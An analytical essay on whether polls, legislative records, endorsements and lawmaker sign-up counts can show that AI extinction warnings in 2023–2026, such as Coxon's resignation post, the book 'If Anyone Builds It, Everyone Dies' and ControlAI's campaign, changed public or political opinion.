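SmarterArticles cites a Yahoo News survey by YouGov from October 2025, in which 53% of Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of this in a Politico poll that began five days after Coxon's post. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. These polls measured different things, so the ten-point increases between them may not reflect rising fear. The table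 also includes The Argument's survey from the summer.

| Poll | When | Who answered | Subject of the question | Answers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | Very or somewhat likely | 53% |
| The Argument | 29 May – 3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
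| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Almost certain, significant or moderate | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026 | Adults | How concerned people are that future AI systems could threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

If the polls are read as one series that includes The Argument's figure, belief in extinction halved by June and then more than doubled by September. A simpler and much more plausible explanation is that the pollsters asked different questions. Without changing their mind, someone who gives extinction a one in ten chance could reasonably tell Yahoo that it is unlikely, Politico that the risk is moderate, and Quinnipiac that they are very concerned. That person would add to Politico's and Quinnipiac's figures but not to Yahoo's.

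The results also depend on which answers someone adds up. Politico's 63% consists of 17% who thought destruction almost certain, 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. Without the "moderate" group, the total is 37%. Quinnipiac's 73% includes 35% who were only somewhat concerned, and without them the total is 38%. Using the stricter totals only for September would change the series from 53%, 63%, 73% to 53%, 37%, 38%, turning an apparent rise in concern into an apparent fall.

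Sampling error is a minor problem by comparison. Politico's margin was 2.2 points, so chance is unlikely to account for a ten-point gap.

The same two September polls show how much results depend on the options offered. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Many people who would choose a pause over continuing would rather slow down if they can, which probably explains the 18-point gap better than a drop in support for stopping within two weeks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

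### The same question before and after

To measure a change, we need a question that a pollster asked in the same words before and after 8 September. Quinnipiac's question about survival doesn't appear among those it repeated from its earlier AI polls, but Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The table combines its September results with earlier ones from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

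| Release date | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| 30 March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| 30 September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

All of the increase came before April 2026. Quinnipiac described the September figure as little changed, even though the summer's accidents and Coxon's post had come in between. If these events made Americans gloomier about AI in general, the effect had disappeared by late September or was too small for the poll to detect.

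This is evidence against a broad change of mood, but weaker evidence against a rise in fear of extinction, because people can find AI as useful as ever at work and still become more afraid of what a future system might do. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. Coxon's warning was mostly about the second danger, and Quinnipiac's question about daily life hardly measures concern about it.

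YouGov's repeated question about the end of the human race is much closer to what Coxon wrote. YouGov found the large rise among liberals in its September wave, but its previous published result for that question was from early April. The Hugging Face break-in happened during those five months, so comparing the two results can't isolate the effect of one post. YouGov also wrote that concerns were "rising quickly" in a poll from 18 to 21 September. That rise would be evidence about Coxon only if the earlier poll in the comparison came from just before his post.

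#### Britain

YouGov ran the first British poll after the post, two days later on 10 September. *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". People might call that prospect realistic without expecting it to happen, as they might with a house fire. YouGov's American question asked about concern, so the two countries' answers aren't comparable.

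YouGov's poll from 10 September was well timed to capture the immediate reaction, but it shows a change only if YouGov had asked Britons an identically worded question shortly before. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its findings to "a series of warnings" that week, of which Coxon's was only one.

#### Polls in progress on the day

The unexpected-event design needs a survey that was already collecting answers when the news broke, and nobody appears to have published one. YouGov's regular polls for the Economist probably missed the day of Coxon's post, which was a Tuesday. Those in early March, May and September 2026 each ran over a weekend and closed on a Monday. If YouGov kept to that pattern, it finished one poll the day before the post and began another three days after it. Two polls that close together would be nearly as good, provided both included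 the same question about extinction.

### Other warnings in the same fortnight

A before-and-after comparison around 8 September would also have to account for other warnings. Days before Coxon posted, Sam Altman and other leaders of OpenAI said that AI was entering a frightening phase that might be hard to control. By 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a long essay calling on American AI companies to slow down together. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Politico's poll began on 13 September, so its respondents could have been reacting to Altman, Amodei or Musk. About half thought AI leaders sincerely believed their warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

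If Amodei published his essay in response to the alarm over Coxon's post, any effect of the essay is partly an effect of the post. If he would have published it that week anyway, the essay is a confounder. Only Amodei and his colleagues are likely to know which is true.

### October and November

Nobody appears to have published an American poll from October or November that repeats an extinction question from before the resignation, so the available evidence is indirect. In the AP-NORC survey just before the November elections, AI ranked well behind the economy among voters' concerns, so the September alarm had not made AI a leading issue. But AI could still have risen from a very low rank to a slightly higher one.

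In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that about half of people still used AI every week, and that their concerns were mainly about privacy and trust. Weekly use is weak evidence of whether people remained afraid, since someone can fear superintelligence and still use a chatbot to write emails. The emphasis on privacy is more informative, because it suggests that everyday worries were still prominent after the headlines about extinction had passed.

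In March, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be negative and 16% expected them to be positive. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?* (2026) covered the subject again on 5 November. Comparing the two polls could help show whether the general mood worsened over those eight months. It can't show whether fear of extinction lasted, because anger about jobs or data centres would affect the answers just as much.

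### What the post can take credit for

Coxon's post had some clear effects. It led to his interviews, and Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% in reply to it. Hubinger presumably would not have published those words that night without the post. Many people also saw the warning, including some, like Forlini's friend, who didn't normally follow AI.

Public hostility to AI was already high before the post appeared, so the post can't be credited with that level of hostility. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Americans thought AI development was moving too fast. Majorities had turned against data centres months earlier, and Quinnipiac had recorded a rise in pessimism by the end of March. We also can't attribute Politico's 63% or Quinnipiac's 73% to Coxon, because neither pollster has published earlier results for the same question.

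We don't know whether he changed many minds about extinction. The post probably had little direct effect on national opinion, even with 150 million views. If those views came from 30 million people, half of them American, the post reached about 6% of the country's adults. If one in ten of those adults became newly concerned, the share of all adults who are concerned would rise by 0.6 percentage points, far too little for an ordinary poll to detect. A larger effect would have to come mostly from news coverage and people talking to each other.

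Existing data could narrow this down. X has hourly figures for the post, which would show whether its views rose sharply before or after Hubinger's reply and how many separate accounts saw it. Wikipedia's daily view counts for its page on existential risk from AI are public, and anyone could subtract the page's normal traffic to see how many days the extra attention lasted.

The most useful opinion data would come from a pollster that asks about extinction every day. Only three full days, 9 to 11 September, separated the post from Amodei's essay. If the pollster interviewed 300 people a day, comparing those three days with the three before the post would give 900 people in each period and a margin of error of about 4.6 points on the change. That would be enough to confirm or rule out a ten-point jump in the first few days.

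To find out whether a change lasted, the Annenberg Public Policy Center could repeat its summer questions in early 2027. The comparison would measure the combined effect of everything since June and July, including the warnings by Altman and Amodei. To separate out the effect of Coxon's resignation, Annenberg could ask people whether they remember it, but those who do were probably following AI already.

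## Whether effects on politicians and journalists can be traced

Even a daily poll of the public would miss an effect on the few hundred people who write laws and decide what newspapers cover. Suppose *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had persuaded 20 senators and 50 editors but nobody else. It might have changed American policy, but its sales and the national polls would look the same as if it had persuaded no one.

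### A few readers or millions of voters

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the usual example of a book that gained influence through a small audience, since its readers included Musk, Gates and Altman. Soares also had powerful readers in mind. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he recalls that private meetings with elected officials in Washington went so well that he told Yudkowsky it was a good time for a book.

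Research on American politics gives this argument some support. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared nearly 1,800 proposed policy changes with what different groups wanted. Once they accounted for the preferences of wealthy people and organised interest groups, the average voter's preference made almost no difference to the outcome.

The opposing view is that politicians act on voters' priorities, so a senator persuaded by a book will do little until the issue can win or lose elections. Events in September 2026 fit this view. *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, described possible presidential candidates rushing out AI proposals months after the public had turned against data centres. Most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but few voters ranked AI among their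 top issues, so President Trump risked little by resisting stricter oversight.

Both views could be partly right. Voters may decide whether politicians want a law on AI, while a few well-informed legislators and their staff decide what goes into it.

Researchers have five main ways to look for influence on officials.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and endorsements | Someone is willing to be publicly associated with a message | The person may already have agreed, or may agree with only part of it |
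| Mentions in legislative records | A work or idea reached a debate by a certain date | The speaker may be rejecting the idea, and nothing may follow |
| Counts of supportive legislators | How large a group is and how fast it grows | Campaigners usually do the counting, and mild demands attract more names |
| Bills citing a work | Whoever drafted the bill found the work useful | Drafters choose reasons that will persuade others, and most bills fail |
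| Interviews with officials | What officials believe influenced them | People are polite, forget, and like to seem well read |

### The book in Congress

MIRI reported that members of Congress said the book had influenced them, but it gave no names or numbers and didn't say what these members had thought before. Politicians risk little by praising a book in private, and Soares wrote before publication that none of the members of Congress who had done so were yet willing to endorse it publicly. He has heard the objection that elected officials say what their supporters want to hear, and he isn't free to share the details of many of his conversations.

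At least one member of Congress, California Democrat Brad Sherman, has held up the book at a hearing and recommended it. According to his office's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, the book's title sums up the risk, and Soares advised on the bill. This is the clearest documented link between the book and legislation.

But Sherman was worried long before the book. In a 2007 speech, he called engineered intelligence a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons. The book may have given him a convenient way to make the point, and Soares may have changed what the bill contains. The bill would pay for research into preventing AI systems from developing goals of their own. It wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence, and Sherman's office thinks a future pause is unlikely.

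Bernie Sanders has proposed something much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares want, but traces of their book are harder to find in his record. He was already talking about humans losing control of AI in the summer of 2025, before the book came out. He attributed that fear to very knowledgeable people, including one he had spoken to that day (quoted in *Bernie Sanders (I-VT) mentions AI loss of control risk*). In a Senate speech in February 2026, he credited Geoffrey Hinton and some researchers he had met in California (Congressional Record, 2026). A month later, his draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* quoted two open letters (Sanders, 2026).

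On 3 September, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gave different reasons than he had before, mainly the summer's accidents and AI companies' past promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

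The speech, the draft and the announcement don't mention the book. It could still have influenced Sanders, because he didn't name the researchers he met in California, where MIRI is based, and they could have included MIRI staff. His changing reasons also show why a bill is poor evidence of what persuaded its sponsor. From the September announcement alone, we might conclude that the accidents had alarmed him, but he had voiced the same fear a year earlier.

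Concern in Congress was also growing before the book reached readers. *Congress Asks Better Questions* describes a hearing in the summer of 2025 at which members asked unusually serious questions about *artificial general intelligence*, AI that could match people at most mental work. In *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares collected statements by politicians of both parties and wrote that the world had made progress in the few months since the book went to print.

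Later events gave House members other reasons to worry. An account published by Rep. Min's office describes their concern about Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company limited who could use it.

Interviews could help separate these influences if the interviewer didn't work for MIRI and didn't mention the book at first. A researcher could ask legislators and their staff what had shaped their view of AI, and count how many named the book unprompted. Comparing their answers with what they said in public before September 2025 would show whether their views had changed. Officials who agreed to take part would probably be more interested in AI than those who refused.

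#### Journalists

Journalists leave more written evidence than politicians, but reviews of the book and interviews with its authors don't show that it influenced later reporting. Changes in stories about other topics would be better evidence. Among reporters who covered AI throughout 2025, researchers could check whether those who interviewed Yudkowsky or Soares later brought up loss of control more often than the others in ordinary stories about new products. They would also need each reporter's earlier articles, because those who asked for an interview may have been more worried to begin with.

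Distinctive phrases are another way to trace influence. MIRI says that "grown, not crafted", the book's description of how companies produce AI systems they don't fully understand, is increasingly part of public discussion. The phrase is easier to trace than a word like "superintelligence", which was common before the book. But in April 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already repeated a colleague's remark that AI systems are grown more than they are built. A journalist who writes that AI is "grown" could have picked up the idea from the book or from Amodei.

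### Endorsements from national-security figures

The endorsers with national security backgrounds included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre; Suzanne Spaulding, a former senior official at the Department of Homeland Security; and two former members of the White House National Security Council staff. All four had left those jobs, so they risked less than the elected officials MIRI approached, most of whom declined to comment.

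Five of the seven security professionals approached praised the book strongly. That is impressive for a book with such an alarming title, but the sample is very small. Even if it had been random, the share of all such professionals who would praise the book could be anywhere from about 30% to 96%. It wasn't random, because MIRI mostly chose people whose endorsement would be useful. But MIRI knew little about many of these people's views on AI, which makes their praise more informative than praise from friends.

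The endorsements may also reflect opinions people had held for years. One person who helped find endorsers guessed that the book would have received roughly the same praise in 2021. If so, the book didn't have to persuade these people. They were already sympathetic, and MIRI found this out by asking them.

An endorser may not accept the main claim. The computer security expert Bruce Schneier signed the one-sentence statement about extinction in May 2023. Two days after its release, he wrote that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction, but that he considered the risk from AI comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. He later endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as well, so anyone treating endorsements as belief in the extinction risk would have counted him twice.

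### The open letters

| Letter | Who signed | What officials then said or did |
|---|---|---|
| **March 2023:** pause the training of the most powerful AI systems for six months | Over 1,000 people at first, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and eventually more than 30,000 | Some members of the European Parliament shared part of the concern and called for a global summit; no government imposed a pause |
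| **May 2023:** reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | The British prime minister and the president of the European Commission quoted it in speeches |
| **October 2025:** prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many public figures | Sanders quoted it in a draft bill in March 2026 and proposed a ban that September |
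| **July 2026:** support tools for deliberately pacing AI development | More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies | Little visible response from either American party |

The March 2023 letter did not achieve its immediate aim. Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026) reports Sanders complaining that Congress had done nothing since. But he quoted the letter at length in his own bill three years after it appeared. That bill was about data centres, and the two letters it quotes are only two of the 16 warnings and proposals it lists, many of which are predictions about jobs.

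The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the May 2023 statement. Two months later, a Senate hearing spent a surprising amount of time on extinction, according to *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*. The witnesses, Amodei, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had all signed the statement. Senators could have been responding to the statement or to what the witnesses told them in person.

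That December, the Senate held a private forum on "doomsday scenarios". Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, submitted a statement warning that humans would lose control of AI smarter than themselves. So MIRI had access to senior politicians nearly two years before its book came out. ITIF, a technology think tank, took the other side in its *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), comparing such fears to earlier worries that physicists were playing God with particle accelerators. A keyword search would count both statements as mentions of AI doom.

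The effects of the October 2025 statement are hard to separate from the book's because the statement appeared five weeks later and its demand was similar. Anyone who became interested in a ban that autumn could have heard the idea from either or both. Sanders's draft at least shows which one he thought worth quoting.

Politicians largely ignored the July 2026 letter. Several current employees at AI companies, including researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, later endorsed Sanders's bill, according to ABC News. The bill had little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress.

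### Counting lawmakers in Britain

The best dated counts come from ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs British politicians and asks them to sign a statement. The group's term *parliamentarians* includes members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and devolved legislatures such as the Scottish Parliament.

| Date | Supporters | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | None | – |
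| December 2025 | More than 100 | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems |
| 5 May 2026 | 125, of whom 93 sat in the Commons or Lords | The same |
| 30 July 2026 | More than 125 | Recognition of superintelligence as a security threat |
| 11 September 2026 | More than 70 members of the Commons or Lords | A ban on superintelligence and a global treaty |

The December 2025 figure comes from Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* and the July figure from Fortune (2026). The May count and its breakdown come from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. The September figure is lower because the demand was much tougher and the devolved legislatures weren't included. If everyone who signed in September had also signed the earlier statement, about three-quarters of that statement's 93 Westminster supporters had moved on to backing a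 ban.

*What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers*, an account by one of ControlAI's advisers, recalls MPs and staffers predicting that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". Over 100 did. But a politician could sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* without expecting extinction. The statement reports that scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, while its own claim is that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security".

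#### Who counts, and compared with what

lgonza and a co-author call the campaign one of the fastest in recent British political history. They belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, much of their data came from ControlAI, and its staff could comment on the draft. They disclose all this. The signatories' names are public, so outsiders can at least check the total.

The rate of signing is less certain. lgonza dates the start of the outreach to December 2024, which gives about 94 signatories a year. According to the adviser's account, briefings began in September 2024, which lowers the rate to 75. Both rates are well above the 45 a year that lgonza gives for Zero Hour, a climate campaign that also asks politicians to back a specific position.

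About 48.5% of the politicians who didn't already support the campaign signed after meeting ControlAI. Those who accept a meeting may be unusually open to the message, and nobody knows how many would have signed anyway because AI was so often in the news. ControlAI could find out more by choosing at random which politicians to invite first. The economist Jonas Hjort and colleagues did something similar in Brazil, inviting randomly chosen mayors to a session about research on tax reminder letters. Attending the session made a mayor's town about 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters.

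The British count is weak evidence about the effect of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, because the campaign began long before the book was published. ControlAI's records of when each politician signed could show whether signings became more frequent after September 2025.

#### From signatures to law

lgonza's figures give some support to each side of the argument about voters. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures. Nearly all the rest came from contact with about three full-time staff. Persuading politicians directly was clearly a better way to collect names.

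But the most successful campaign in the comparison relied on public pressure. In Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, launched in 2005, around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs to demand a climate law. Some 412 MPs signed a motion in support, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. Voters already widely accepted that climate change was a problem, whereas few had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI began.

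ControlAI has so far secured bills and debates, but no law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI drafted a bill for a ban, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government did not consider the bill the right approach, although 15 former ministers had signed a letter supporting it.

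lgonza found records of at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the AI industry or its supporters over five quarters, and about one with ControlAI. A count of supportive legislators would not show this imbalance.

### Process tracing

Dates alone can rule out some claims of influence. Lichtenberg listed Sanders's bill and a Labour MP's proposed ban among the political responses to Coxon's post of 8 September. But Sanders had announced his bill five days before the post. If the Labour MP was Sobel, he introduced his proposal on the day of the post, using text that ControlAI must have written earlier.

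*Process tracing* extends this kind of check to a whole chain of events. The researcher sets out each step by which a letter or book might have changed a policy, then lists the documents and dates that should exist if the story is true. The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it would be if the story were true than if it were false:

weight = P(evidence if the story is true) ÷ P(evidence if it is false).

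Political scientists distinguish two useful kinds of test. A story must pass a *hoop test* to remain plausible. Suppose the evidence would turn up 95% of the time if the story were true and 50% of the time if it were false. Finding it multiplies the odds of the story by only 1.9 (95 ÷ 50), but failing to find it cuts them to a tenth of what they were (5 ÷ 50). In a *smoking gun* test, finding the evidence strongly supports the story, but not finding it barely weakens it. Suppose a frank internal memo would turn up 20% of the time if the story were true and 1% of the time if it were false. Finding one multiplies the odds by 20, and not finding one lowers them by only about a fifth (80 ÷ 99 ≈ 0.8).

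#### The 2023 statement and the British government

Take the claim that the statement of 30 May 2023 led Rishi Sunak's government to treat extinction from AI as a serious possibility.

| Evidence to expect if the claim is true | What exists |
|---|---|
| The government was not already taking the risk seriously | On 24 May, after Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, his office listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed |
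| Ministers reacted quickly | Sunak responded that the government was looking very carefully at the matter |
| A new policy followed | On 7 June he announced a global summit on AI safety, but £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI dated from April |
| Government documents used the statement's words | Sunak quoted it in a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit |
| Internal papers or officials' testimony showed a change of plan | None appears to be public |

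The first row is a hoop test, and the claim does badly on it because Sunak's office mentioned the danger six days before the statement came out. The three executives he met that week also signed the statement, so they may have influenced him in person and then repeated the message in public.

The evidence still supports a weaker claim, that the statement gave Sunak a sentence, signed by famous people, that he could use to justify a summit he may already have been planning. He quoted it, so he found it useful, but he might have held the same summit and quoted someone else.

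To find out whether the statement brought the summit forward or made it focus more on extinction, researchers would need drafts and emails from the eight days between 30 May and 7 June. The British government normally has 20 years to transfer such records to the National Archives. Sunak's former advisers could be interviewed now, preferably by someone who doesn't mention the statement until they have said when they began planning the summit.
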